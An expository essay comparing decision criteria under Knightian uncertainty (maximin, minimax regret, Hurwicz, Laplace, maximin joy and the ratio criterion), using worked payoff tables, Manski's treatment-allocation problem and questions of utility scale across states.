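# Choosing between regret and utility under Knightian uncertainty

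## Deciding when no probabilities are available

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result of each option depends on facts the agent does not know. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability, adding the products, and taking the option with the highest total. This requires probabilities, but under Knightian uncertainty the agent has no single probability distribution over the ways the world might be. Since about 1950, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules that do not need one. The best known are maximin, which selects the option whose worst result is least bad, and minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. These two rules often select different options.

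### Risk and uncertainty

Knightian uncertainty is named after the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) kept the word "risk" for cases where people know what share of a group of similar instances turns out each way. For a perfect die, arithmetic gives each face a chance of one in six, without any need to throw it. The chance of a fire can't be calculated this way, but an insurer can estimate it by counting how many buildings have burned in the past. Once a firm knows the proportion, it can treat the hazard as an ordinary cost. For instance, a steady share of champagne bottles burst, so the producer adds the breakage to the price, and it matters little whether the share is large or small.

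Uncertainty, in Knight's sense, exists when nobody can form a group of sufficiently similar cases. His example is a manufacturer considering a large investment in his factory's capacity. The manufacturer can calculate an estimate from whatever he can measure, but he can't use arithmetic or past records to find the probability that the estimate is wrong, because too few cases are similar enough to his own.

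Knight saw every gradation between risk and uncertainty, from a uniform class of insured hazards to a wholly unique judgement. He noted that a manufacturer will usually form a view of how far to trust his own estimate, and that this view has the same form as a probability. He even held, with some reservations, that whether the uncertainty can be measured makes no difference to conduct in a single decision taken by itself. By contrast, theorists who write of Knightian uncertainty today usually mean that the agent has no single probability distribution to act on and may therefore need a different kind of rule.

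John Maynard Keynes drew a parallel distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937). He did not consider roulette uncertain, and he considered the weather only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead. He saw no scientific basis for calculating any probability in these cases, and wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, and that they mostly behave as if they had calculated the expected value. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads him as treating uncertainty as the general condition of knowledge and quantifiable risk as the special case.

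Keynes had already argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, objected that Keynes mistook a difficulty in finding a number for the absence of one. He likened Keynes to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others. Anyone who accepts this objection will want the manufacturer to settle on a probability, however rough, and go back to expected utility.

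Policy advisers face this problem in practice. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes a doctor who must either keep a patient under surveillance or treat aggressively. The right choice depends on how the harm from the illness compares with the harm from the treatment's side effects. In many such problems, data combined with defensible assumptions yield only bounds on the quantities that matter, and even an unlimited sample would not fully close the gap between them. Manski wants researchers to report these bounds instead of exact predictions that rest on fragile assumptions. A planner who receives only bounds then needs a rule for choosing what to do.

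### The parts of a decision

A *state* is one complete way the world might be, in the respects that matter to the decision. Knight's manufacturer needs only two states, one in which demand for his goods grows and one in which it stays flat. The states must cover every relevant possibility, and no two may hold at once. An *act* is an option, described by its outcome in each state, and the *menu* is the set of available acts. The manufacturer's menu has two acts, enlarging the works and leaving them as they are.

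A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, not a sum of money. The usual scale is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, named after the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who derived it from preferences among gambles with known odds. The best outcome can be given utility 1 and the worst 0. An intermediate outcome then has utility 0.7 if the agent is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. The gambles can use a die or an urn whose contents the agent has counted, so the method works even if the agent has no probabilities for the states themselves.

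The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary, because replacing a utility u with c × u + d, where c is positive, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. It is therefore meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another, though we can still say that the step from one outcome to a second is twice as large as the step from the second to a third. The rules discussed below rely on comparisons of levels or of steps.

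Some choices need no probabilities. One act *dominates* another if its payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. An agent who takes the dominating act cannot end up worse off than with the dominated one, as long as the choice does not influence which state is true. If enlarging the works would attract customers, for example, "demand grows" depends on the manufacturer's act, and he has to redefine his states. Hardly anyone disputes that an agent should avoid dominated acts.

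Dominance ranks few pairs of acts. It cannot rank two acts if each does better in at least one state. Enlarging the works, for example, is better if demand grows and worse if it stays flat. If the payoffs of two acts are random, one dominates the other half the time with two states, one time in eight with four, and one time in 512 with ten. People also tend to discard plainly inferior options before they deliberate, which leaves those that dominance cannot rank.

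### Four criteria

A *criterion* is a rule that ranks or selects the acts on a menu. The four classical criteria assume that the agent has a table of payoffs and knows nothing about the states except which ones are possible. Other criteria suit an agent who can rule out some probability distributions over the states. The distributions that remain are the agent's set of priors. Below, u(a, s) denotes the payoff of act a in state s.

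*Maximin*, often named after the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the act whose lowest u(a, s) is highest. Writers often present the decision as a game against nature, and *Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) is an axiomatic study of such criteria. Preparing for the worst makes sense against a human opponent in a zero-sum game, because the opponent is trying to bring it about. Nature has no such aim, so the case for maximin has to rest on the value of a guaranteed minimum. Securing that minimum can mean giving up the chance of a much larger payoff. Offered a choice between (0, 100) and (1, 1), where the numbers are payoffs in two states, a maximin agent takes (1, 1), and it would still take the safe act if the 1s shrank to 0.00001 and the 100 grew to a million.

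Under *minimax regret*, which the statistician Leonard Savage suggested in 1951 as an improvement on maximin, the agent chooses the act whose highest regret is lowest. The *regret* of act a in state s is the highest payoff that any act on the menu gives in s, minus u(a, s). Regret in this sense need not involve any feeling. In the example just given, (0, 100) has regrets of 1 and 0, while (1, 1) has regrets of 0 and 99, so a minimax-regret agent takes the gamble.

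Both of these rules judge an act by one bad state. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed to look at the best one too. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, he introduced his rule in a three-page note of February 1951, for situations where the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. Choose a weight β between 0 and 1, and score each act by

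β × (its highest payoff) + (1 − β) × (its lowest payoff).

The Hurwicz criterion scores an act as β times its highest payoff plus 1 − β times its lowest. With β = 0 this is maximin, and with β = 1 only the highest payoff counts. An agent can find its own β by considering a simple choice. If it is indifferent between an act that pays (0, 1) and a sure payoff of 3/8, its β is 3/8. Because the score depends only on the highest and lowest payoffs, an act that does well in 99 states out of 100 can tie with one that does well in a single state.

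*Laplace's rule*, finally, treats all the states as equally probable and selects the act with the highest average payoff. It is expected utility with the missing probabilities supplied by a principle of indifference, which gives states equal chances when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. Knight distrusted this step. He argued that people who give a coin even odds know that there is no reason to expect heads, rather than merely lacking one, and that people ignorant about a unique business venture have no such knowledge. Yet he granted that someone who must bet on an urn of red and black balls, without knowing how many there are of each, has to act as if the chances were equal. Keynes's objection was more technical. According to Ramsey, Keynes showed that the principle in its usual form leads to contradictions and tried to state precise conditions under which it would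 be valid, though Ramsey did not think this attempt succeeded.

### A table that separates them

The choice of criterion can matter because, even with only four acts and four states, the four criteria can each select a different act. The columns on the right show the number by which each criterion ranks the acts.

| Act | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Average | Lowest payoff | Hurwicz score | Highest regret |
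|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2β | 2 |
| a2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| a3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4β | 2 |
| a4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3β | 1 |

No act dominates another. Laplace's rule selects a1, which has the highest average payoff, and maximin selects a2, the only act that never yields 0. Hurwicz's rule also selects a2 when β is below 1/4, but it selects a3 above that value, because a3's score of 4β then exceeds a2's score of 1. The best payoffs in the four states are 2, 4, 1 and 1. Subtracting each act's payoffs from these gives regrets of (0, 2, 1, 0) for a1, (1, 3, 0, 0) for a2, (2, 0, 1, 1) for a3 and (1, 1, 1, 1) for a4. Minimax regret selects a4 because its largest regret, 1, is the smallest of the four.

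Minimax regret selects a4, but a fair coin toss between a1 and a3 has expected payoffs of (1, 3, 0, ½), which match a4's payoffs in three states and exceed its payoff in the fourth. So no assignment of probabilities to the states makes a4 the single best act, because either a1 or a3 always does at least as well. The coin toss has the same highest regret as a4, so an agent that can randomise would need dominance to break the tie. Whether choosing a4 counts against the criterion depends on whether an agent without probabilities ought to choose as if it had some.

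### Two acts, two states

A smaller table with invented payoffs makes it easier to see what each criterion depends on. Option A is to enlarge the works, and option B is to leave them alone.

| Act | Demand grows | Demand stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

If the manufacturer had a probability p that demand will grow, A would have an expected utility of 4p + (1 − p) and B would have 3(1 − p), so A would be better whenever p was above 1/3. Under Knightian uncertainty, he cannot say whether p is above or below 1/3.

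Maximin selects A, because A's lowest payoff is 1 and B's is 0. Minimax regret also selects A, because A's largest regret is 2 and B's is 4. The average-payoff and Hurwicz criteria select A too. A's average payoff is 2.5 and B's is 1.5. Their Hurwicz scores are 1 + 3β and 3β, where β is the weight on the best payoff, so A scores 1 higher for any β.

These comparisons are between pure acts, with no randomising, and under that restriction the two criteria agree. If the manufacturer could randomise, they would differ. Under maximin he would choose A with probability 1/2, which secures an expected payoff of 2 in both states, while under minimax regret he would choose A with probability 2/3, which holds the expected regret to 4/3 in both. However, a manufacturer cannot easily leave the decision to enlarge a factory to chance.

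The four criteria agree in one table and give four different answers in the other, although both tables contain the same kind of information, a payoff for every act in every state. This raises the question of whether an agent under Knightian uncertainty should use any one of these criteria, or whether each contains a choice that the facts do not settle. Hurwicz's rule explicitly requires someone to set β, and Laplace's rule requires a list of states that deserve equal treatment. Maximin and minimax regret have no parameter to set, which is part of their appeal, but they measure different things. Under maximin, a payoff of 1 counts as 1 in every state. Under minimax regret, it counts as a loss of 3 in a state where the agent could have had 4, and as no loss in a state where 1 was the highest payoff available.

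## What a result is measured against in each state

Maximin and minimax regret look like separate procedures, but they are two cases of one formula. Assign each state s a benchmark c(s), which is a level of payoff to measure results against in that state. Then choose the act a that minimises

the maximum over all states s of [c(s) − u(a, s)].

The expression in brackets is the act's shortfall from the benchmark, which is negative if the act beats the benchmark. If c(s) is 0 in every state, an act's largest shortfall is minus its lowest payoff. Minimizing the largest shortfall then selects the act with the highest minimum payoff, which is the maximin rule. If c(s) is the highest payoff that any act on the menu gives in state s, the shortfall is the act's regret and the rule is minimax regret. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, write both criteria in this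 form, treating the decision as a game in which Nature picks the state and receives c(s) − u(a, s).

The benchmark can also be the lowest payoff on the menu in each state. The *joy* of an act in a state is its payoff minus that lowest payoff, and *maximin joy* selects the act whose smallest joy across the states is largest. The name comes from Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, which mentions the criterion only in passing, inside a proof. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, define it formally as the dual of minimax regret, and Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, study it under another name. Gulko and Leung also point out that the formula allows benchmarks other than these three. An agent could measure results against the average or median payoff in each state, or against a quantile,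 like a student who wants to stay above the mark for a particular grade.

The following four acts, whose payoffs come from Gulko and Leung, separate the three criteria.

| Act | s1 | s2 | Lowest payoff | Highest regret | Lowest joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| X | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Maximin selects Z, minimax regret selects Y and maximin joy selects X because the gap between their benchmarks in the two states, c(s2) − c(s1), differs. Only this gap affects the choice, since adding the same number to c(s) in both states raises every shortfall equally. The formula selects Z if the gap is below 1, X if it is between 1 and 4, Y if it is between 4 and 6, and W if it is above 6. The gap is 0 for maximin, 3 for maximin joy (the lowest payoffs in s1 and s2 are 1 and 4) and 5 for minimax regret (the highest are 4 and 9).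 Raising the benchmark in s2 alone increases every act's shortfall there, which favours the acts that do well in s2. Changing the benchmark can therefore make the formula select any of the four acts, even with the same payoffs and the same pessimism.

Maximin joy does not favor either act when the menu contains only two and neither dominates. Each act is then the worst available in some state, so both have a smallest joy of 0. An example is the manufacturer's choice between enlarging his factory (A, with payoffs 4 if demand grows and 1 if it stays flat) and leaving it as it is (B, with payoffs 0 and 3).

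### When the benchmark cancels

An agent with a single probability distribution p over the states does not need to choose a benchmark. The expected shortfall of act a is

Σ p(s) × [c(s) − u(a, s)] = Σ p(s) × c(s) − Σ p(s) × u(a, s).

The first sum on the right does not depend on a, so it is the same for every act on the menu. The second sum is the expected utility of a. The act with the smallest expected shortfall therefore has the highest expected utility, for any benchmark that does not depend on the act chosen. In particular, minimising expected regret is the same rule as maximising expected utility.

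The manufacturer's case confirms this. A's regret is 0 if demand grows and 2 if it doesn't, and B's is 4 if demand grows and 0 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that demand grows, their expected regrets are 2(1 − p) and 4p. A's is smaller when p is above 1/3, the same threshold as comparing expected utilities gave. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) obtains the result as a special case of a more general rule, for agents who can attach probabilities to groups of states but not always to single states.

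The proof fails when the agent has a set of priors. The agent now evaluates each act under the prior that gives it the largest expected shortfall. Under any one prior, the expected benchmark is still the same for every act. But different acts may have different worst priors, and the expected benchmark can differ between those priors.

Suppose the manufacturer cannot randomise and believes that the probability of growth is between 0.1 and 0.5. All the extreme values he needs occur at these two endpoints.

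| | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of A | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Expected utility of B | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Expected value of the best payoff in each state | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Expected regret of A | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Expected regret of B | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A's lowest expected utility is 1.3 and B's is 1.5, so maxmin expected utility selects B. A's highest expected regret is 1.8 and B's is 2.0, so minimax expected regret selects A. The choice reverses because B's minimum is only 0.2 higher than A's, while the benchmark is 0.4 higher at the prior where B does worst than at the prior where A does worst. Lim and Park also attribute the difference between the two rules to the benchmark, which is the best achievable payoff. They call it the oracle term because only someone who already knew the state could be sure of getting it, and they note that its expected value varies with the prior.

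The benchmark based on the worst payoff moves in the opposite direction. Its expected value, 1 − p, falls from 0.9 to 0.5 across the range. The lowest expected joy is then 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B, so an agent who maximises it selects B. Maximin joy ranked the two acts equally when the manufacturer had no probabilities, but it ranks B higher once he rules some out.

A set of priors also makes the word "regret" ambiguous. The table compares the manufacturer with someone who learns, before choosing, whether demand will grow. He could instead compare himself with someone who learns the correct value of p but not the state. If p is 0.1, that person takes B and expects 2.7, and if p is 0.5, he takes A and expects 2.5. The manufacturer's largest shortfall from these figures is 1.4 with A (when p is 0.1) and 1.0 with B (when p is 0.5). By this measure he should choose B, so two criteria both called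 minimax regret lead to opposite choices with the same payoffs and priors.

*Ex-post* regret compares a result with what someone who knew the state would have achieved, and *ex-ante* regret compares it with what someone who knew only the distribution would have achieved. Hayashi models agents who anticipate ex-post regrets, and *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) also takes the ex-post view. According to *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal LQR with Common Stage-Law Ambiguity* (2026), ex-post regret dominates in control theory, where engineers compare their controller with a clairvoyant one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) argues for the ex-ante version because it isolates the loss from not knowing the distribution. The rule in *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) is also ex-ante in effect, since it measures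 the most that an agent could expect to gain, under any admissible prior, by swapping one act for another.

The two versions can disagree only when the agent knows something about the probabilities but not enough to narrow them to one distribution. With a single prior, both select the act with the highest expected utility. If the agent admits every distribution, both reduce to ordinary minimax regret, because for each state the set then includes a distribution that makes that state certain.

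### Dividing a population between two treatments

The choice of benchmark has practical consequences for a planner who can give different people different treatments. In Manski's problem, the planner must assign a population to treatments A and B. The evidence shows only that mean welfare would lie between L_A and U_A if everyone received A, and between L_B and U_B if everyone received B. Any pair of values within these bounds is possible, and either treatment could be better.

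Let z be the share of the population that receives B. Under maximin, the worst case is that both treatments perform at their lower bounds, which gives welfare of (1 − z) × L_A + z × L_B. This weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the larger bound, so a maximin planner gives everyone the treatment with the higher lower bound, whatever the upper bounds are. In the manufacturer's case, by contrast, neither state was bad for both of his options, so a maximin agent could raise the minimum by randomising.

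Under minimax regret, the planner can go wrong in two ways. If B is better, the people on A lose, and the regret can be as large as (1 − z) × (U_B − L_A). If A is better, the people on B lose, and the regret can be as large as z × (U_A − L_B). Raising z shrinks the first of these amounts and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Solving for z gives Manski's formula for the share that should receive B:

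z = (U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Both differences are positive as long as each treatment might be better than the other. z then lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the planner splits the population however lopsided the bounds are.

Suppose the planner knows that A yields 0.5, but knows only that B yields between 0.2 and 0.9. Maximin assigns everyone to A, because 0.5 is higher than 0.2. Since U_B − L_A is 0.4 and U_A − L_B is 0.3, minimax regret assigns 0.4/0.7 of people, or about 57 per cent, to B. The highest possible regret is then about 0.17, compared with 0.4 if everyone receives A and 0.3 if everyone receives B. Welfare under this split could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.73, whereas giving everyone A guarantees 0.5.

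Manski compares the split to not putting all one's eggs in one basket. Giving everyone A rules out one kind of error but leaves the planner exposed to the other. A split makes both kinds of error but limits the size of each. The same algebra applies to a single agent who randomises. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the smallest achievable maximum regret as the product of the two largest possible losses divided by their sum. For the manufacturer, whose largest losses are 4 and 2, this is 8/6, or 4/3, which he reached by choosing A with probability 2/3. He reaches it only in expectation, since he either enlarges the works or does not. In a large population, the average actually occurs, because 57 per cent of the people receive B.

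*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment often require a planner to give everyone the same treatment rather than dividing people between A and B. Minimax regret then selects B in the example, because B's maximum regret is 0.3 and A's is 0.4, while maximin still selects A. When one option has a known value, minimax regret amounts to comparing that value with the midpoint of the other option's bounds, here 0.55.

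*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) applies this to a planner who knows people's utility under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share who prefer a new policy, but not how strongly they prefer it. Under minimax regret, the planner adopts the policy if the share in favour exceeds the mean utility of the status quo, so if that mean is 0.3, 31 per cent support is enough. Under maximin, the planner keeps the status quo even if 99 per cent want the change, because opponents might lose everything they have and supporters might gain almost nothing.

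### The reasons for each benchmark

Within a single state, a benchmark subtracts the same number from every act's payoff, so it never changes which act is better in that state. An agent who moves from maximin to minimax regret changes how he compares a payoff in one state with a payoff in another, but not his view of the merits of enlarging the works if demand grows. An argument for a benchmark has to support the comparison it makes between states.

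People usually justify a benchmark of zero by the guaranteed floor that comes with maximin. Some agents need such a floor. For example, a firm that must meet a debt payment next month may care only about keeping its income above a certain level. But if falling below that level means bankruptcy, the firm should already have given those outcomes a very low utility. It then needs a further reason to choose by the lowest utility alone, and wanting the highest guaranteed payoff only restates the maximin rule.

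Wald gave little further reason for the minimax rule. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), he conceded that we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximise the statistician's risk, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. He valued the rule largely for the theorems it helped him prove. The zero benchmark may not be his either. In Wald's scheme, as Giocoli describes it, a loss of zero means that the statistician has made the correct decision. Losses recorded this way are already measured against the best available payoff in each state, so minimising the maximum loss is the same as minimax regret, leaving aside the cost of experiments. Savage's 1951 review presented Wald's principle in this form.

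An act's worst payoff can also depend more on the state than on the agent's choice. Puppe and Schlag imagine a firm facing either a recession or a boom, where one act pays (0, 20) and another pays (1, 10). The recession is bad whatever the firm does, but a maximin firm gives up 10 in the boom to gain 1 in the recession. Under minimax regret, the firm takes (0, 20), because that act's largest regret is 1 and the other's is 10. If the second act paid 19.5 in the boom, its largest regret would be 0.5 and the firm would switch to it.

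This responsiveness makes it attractive to measure against the best available payoff. Manski describes regret as measuring how much the agent's ignorance of the state harms the decision. An agent who knew the state would have no regret. The agent does not count the recession against an act, because knowing about it in advance would not have prevented it. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) adds that a rule with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every state, which is also a kind of guarantee.

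This reason has more content than the appeal to a floor, because it identifies a quantity that an agent might want to keep small for its own sake. For instance, a medical authority that commissions research has reason to care how much welfare patients could be losing because of its present ignorance. But that does not mean the authority should choose treatments by that quantity. Patients are not better or worse off because of what another treatment would have achieved, so a patient with a welfare of 0.8 is no worse off because 0.9 was possible. If people suffer from knowing that they chose badly, that suffering belongs in the payoffs, and it arises only if they later find out what the other choice would have brought. "Loss caused by ignorance" is also unclear once there is a set of priors, because it can mean ignorance of the state or of the distribution. In the manufacturer's case, the two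 meanings led to opposite choices.

Savage also preferred regret because an agent who applies maximin to payoffs might ignore even extensive information, as Sadler (2015) explains in *Minimax and the value of information*. One example is the planner who keeps the status quo however the vote turns out. Savage called this ultrapessimism and thought that regret was immune to it. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, disputed this with an example in which minimax regret is ultrapessimistic and maximin is not. He also showed that, in problems with two final acts, any payoff table with at least three states admits an experiment that makes the rule applied to it ultrapessimistic, whether or not the table is in regret form. So the objection counts against maximin in certain problems, including Manski's, but does not favour regret in general.

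Savage's 1951 defence of minimax regret appealed to groups. In Giocoli's account, he held that an individual always has some probabilities and so doesn't need the rule, but that the members of a group may hold different probabilities, with no reason to give anyone's priority. If an act's maximum regret is 2, no member can think the group gave up more than 2 in expected utility by not taking his favourite act, whatever his probabilities. If the manufacturer had partners, enlarging the works would limit every partner's complaint to at most 2, while leaving the works alone could give a partner who was sure of growth a complaint of 4. This is a substantial argument for an agent who has to answer to people with different beliefs, but it assumes that they compare the chosen act with their favourite one. Partners who only wanted to be sure of some minimum would judge the decision by its lowest possible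 utility.

The case for measuring a result against the worst available payoff relies on situations where success is relative. Gulko and Leung describe hunters running from a bear that will catch the slowest of them. They are approaching a bend, beyond which the road may be wet or dry. Sprinting covers a distance of 1 on a wet road and 9 on a dry one, hustling covers 3 or 6, and jogging covers 2 on either. Maximin joy recommends hustling, which is at least 2 ahead of the slowest option on either surface, while minimax regret recommends sprinting.

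But these numbers are distances, and the hunter wants to survive. Gulko and Leung assume that there are enough hunters for someone to pick each option. A hunter who hustles then survives on both surfaces, one who sprints dies if the road is wet, and one who jogs dies if it is dry. With 1 for survival and 0 for death, the payoffs on wet and dry roads are (1, 1) for hustling, (0, 1) for sprinting and (1, 0) for jogging. Hustling dominates both alternatives, so the hunter can choose it without any benchmark. His survival depends on how he does relative to the other runners, and once the payoffs include this, maximin joy adds nothing. An agent choosing alone has no rival who took the worst option, and it is hard to see why his distance from an act that nobody chose should matter unless he happens to care about it. Gulko and Leung claim only that maximin joy is about as reasonable as minimax regret,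 and that the choice between the axioms behind the two depends on the individual and the problem.

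## Comparing utilities across states

An agent can compare a shortfall of 2 in one state with a shortfall of 4 in another only if the payoffs in both states are on the same scale. The agent's preferences do not always determine a common scale, because preferences among lotteries (gambles with known odds) do not fix the zero or the unit of utility. If the agent values outcomes the same way in every state, the same zero and unit can be used for the whole table. Changing them multiplies every payoff by the same positive number and adds the same constant, which never changes which options are best under maximin or minimax regret.

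But tastes can depend on the state. Suppose a man is choosing an insurance policy and doesn't know whether he will fall seriously ill. His preferences among lotteries over the money he would have if he stayed healthy show how much one gain matters to him compared with another in good health. His preferences among lotteries over the money he would have if he fell ill do the same for illness. Neither set of preferences shows whether an extra £1,000 would matter more to him ill or healthy. Economists call a utility function that varies in this way *state-dependent*. It has a separate zero and a separate unit in each state, so replacing u(a, s) with

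k(s) × u(a, s) + d(s),

where k(s) is positive, describes his preferences within each state equally well. To compare payoffs between states, he needs a further convention or judgement that fixes k(s) and d(s).

### The ratio criterion

Maximin compares levels of payoff and minimax regret compares differences. An agent can also compare ratios. The *ratio criterion* divides an act's payoff in each state by the best payoff available there, and selects the act whose lowest ratio is highest. Computer scientists use it, under the name *competitive ratio*, to judge online algorithms, which have to act on each part of their input before the rest arrives. The standard illustration is a skier who does not know how long the season will last and can either rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. If she rents for nine days and buys on the tenth, she spends at most 19 in a season where someone who knew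 its length would have spent 10. She therefore never pays more than 1.9 times the minimum. (With costs, a low ratio is better.)

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2000), in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, study the competitive ratio, alongside maximin and minimax regret, as a general rule for choice. For simplicity, they assume that all payoffs are positive. *Fine Control of Conservatism for Robust Optimization by Adjustable Regret* (2021) points out that the competitive ratio rule is equivalent to minimising *relative regret*, which is regret divided by the best payoff in the state. An act that yields a third of the best payoff has a relative regret of two thirds. Terlizzese (2008), in *Relative Minimax*, calls the criterion "appealingly unit free", because multiplying all the payoffs in a state by the same number does not change the ratios.

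The ratios do depend on the zero. Spending nothing is a natural zero for the skier's costs, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no natural zero, even for an agent with the same tastes in every state. In Puppe and Schlag's example, a firm chooses between two acts with payoffs (0, 20) and (1, 10) in a recession and a boom. The lowest ratio is 0 for the first act and 1/2 for the second, so the ratio criterion selects the second. Adding 2 to every payoff gives (2, 22) and (3, 12), which represent the same preferences. The lowest ratios are now about 0.67 and 0.55, so the criterion selects the first act. As we add larger constants, the ratio between the best payoffs in the two states approaches 1, and the ratio criterion ends up agreeing with minimax regret.

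### Changing the scale in one state

The manufacturer's choice between expanding his factory (A) and leaving it alone (B) shows how changing the zero or unit of utility in a single state affects each criterion. The payoffs in brackets are for growing and flat demand.

| Version | A | B | Lowest payoff (A, B) | Highest regret (A, B) | Lowest ratio (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 1) | (0, 3) | 1, 0 | 2, 4 | 1/3, 0 |
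| Add 5 if demand grows | (9, 1) | (5, 3) | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 1/3, 5/9 |
| Triple if demand stays flat | (4, 3) | (0, 9) | 3, 0 | 6, 4 | 1/3, 0 |

All three criteria select A in the original version. Adding 5 to both payoffs in the growth state shifts the zero of that state's utility scale. Maximin and the ratio criterion then select B, because B's payoff in that state is no longer 0. Minimax regret still selects A, because the benchmark and the payoffs rise equally and the regrets do not change. Tripling both payoffs in the flat state instead changes that state's unit of utility. Minimax regret then selects B, because A's regret there rises from 2 to 6. The ratio criterion still selects A, because the ratios do not change. Maximin also selects A, but only because B's lowest payoff is still 0. In other tables, changing the unit in one state can reverse maximin's choice too, because it changes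 the payoff levels.

Maximin requires payoff levels to be comparable across states, though for choices between pure acts only their order matters. Minimax regret requires payoff differences to be comparable across states, and the ratio criterion requires a meaningful zero in every state.

With more acts, the choice can depend almost entirely on the convention. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) gives an example with three acts that pay (10, 10, 2), (1, 30, 1) and (4, 18, 7) in dollars, where utility equals the number of dollars. The highest regrets are 20, 9 and 12, so minimax regret selects the second act. Now suppose a dollar is worth less to the agent in the second state, so we multiply the payoffs there by some k below 1. Minimax regret still selects the second act if k is above 0.75, but selects the third if k is between 0.3 and 0.75, and the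 first if k is below 0.3.

Moving the zeros has a similar effect on maximin. In Bonanno's table, maximin selects the third act, but it selects the first if we add 10 to every payoff in the third state, and the second if we add 30 to every payoff in the first and third states. In general, someone who is free to set the zeros can make maximin select any act that is uniquely best in some state, by raising the payoffs in all the other states until every act's lowest payoff is in that state.

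### Why a single prior helps

An agent who maximises expected utility can ignore the zeros for the same reason he can ignore the benchmark. Adding 5 in the growth state raises the expected utility of both acts equally, so A is still better whenever p, the probability that demand grows, is above 1/3. Tripling the payoffs in the flat state raises this threshold to 3/5. A manufacturer who puts p at 1/2 and keeps that prior would therefore switch from A to B.

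He can cancel the change of unit by adjusting the prior. Tripling the odds of growth raises p from 1/2 to 3/4, and the expected utilities of A and B go from 2.5 and 1.5 to 3.75 and 2.25. Both are 1.5 times what they were, so he makes the same choice. The adjustment works because a state's probability and unit affect expected utility only through their product. An observer therefore can't tell from his choices whether he thinks flat demand is likely or cares a great deal about what happens if demand is flat. But someone whose probabilities come from records can't make this adjustment. Knight's insurer, for example, can't change the frequency of fires to suit a new unit of utility, so he also needs units that are comparable across states.

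The adjustment fails for a set of priors. Suppose again that the manufacturer puts the probability of growth between 0.1 and 0.5. Before the change of unit, maxmin expected utility selected B and minimising the highest expected regret selected A. If he triples the payoffs in the flat state and also triples the odds of growth under every prior, his range becomes 0.25 to 0.75. The lowest expected utility is now 3.25 for A and 2.25 for B, so maxmin expected utility selects A. The highest expected regret is 4.5 for A and 3 for B, so minimising it selects B. The choices reverse because the combined change multiplies expected payoffs by 2.5 at the lowest probability of growth, where A does worst, but only by 1.5 at the highest, where B does worst. The choice of unit therefore matters when probabilities are uncertain, whereas an agent with a single prior can offset it if he is free to revise that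 prior.

### Criteria that remove the unit

Wilson (2025), in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*, addresses the same problem in choices with several objectives. Each option has a score on every objective, but the user's exact weights for the objectives are unknown, so each possible set of weights is treated as a state. Changing the zeros of the objectives does not affect maximum regret, but changing their units can alter which option minimises it. Relative regret is instead sensitive to the zeros and not the units. Wilson proposes dividing regret by a quantity that depends on the units but not the zeros, such as the gap between the best and worst available utilities.

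For a choice between two acts, this repair removes too much information about the size of the payoff differences. If the manufacturer divides each regret by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in that state, A has regrets of 0 and 1 and B has regrets of 1 and 0. The two acts tie, and would still tie if A's advantage in the growth state were a million times larger. Dividing by the average regret in each state, another of Wilson's options, also produces a tie.

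On larger menus, dividing by the gap between the best and worst payoffs in each state separates the acts. For the four acts from Gulko and Leung, W = (1, 9), X = (3, 6), Y = (2, 7) and Z = (4, 4), it selects X, whereas ordinary minimax regret selects Y. Dividing by the gap also makes minimax regret, which measures against the best payoff, always agree with maximin joy, which measures against the worst, because an act's distances from the two add up to the gap. But the unit in each state now depends on the other acts on the menu, and it is not obvious why the gap between their payoffs should measure how much the state matters.

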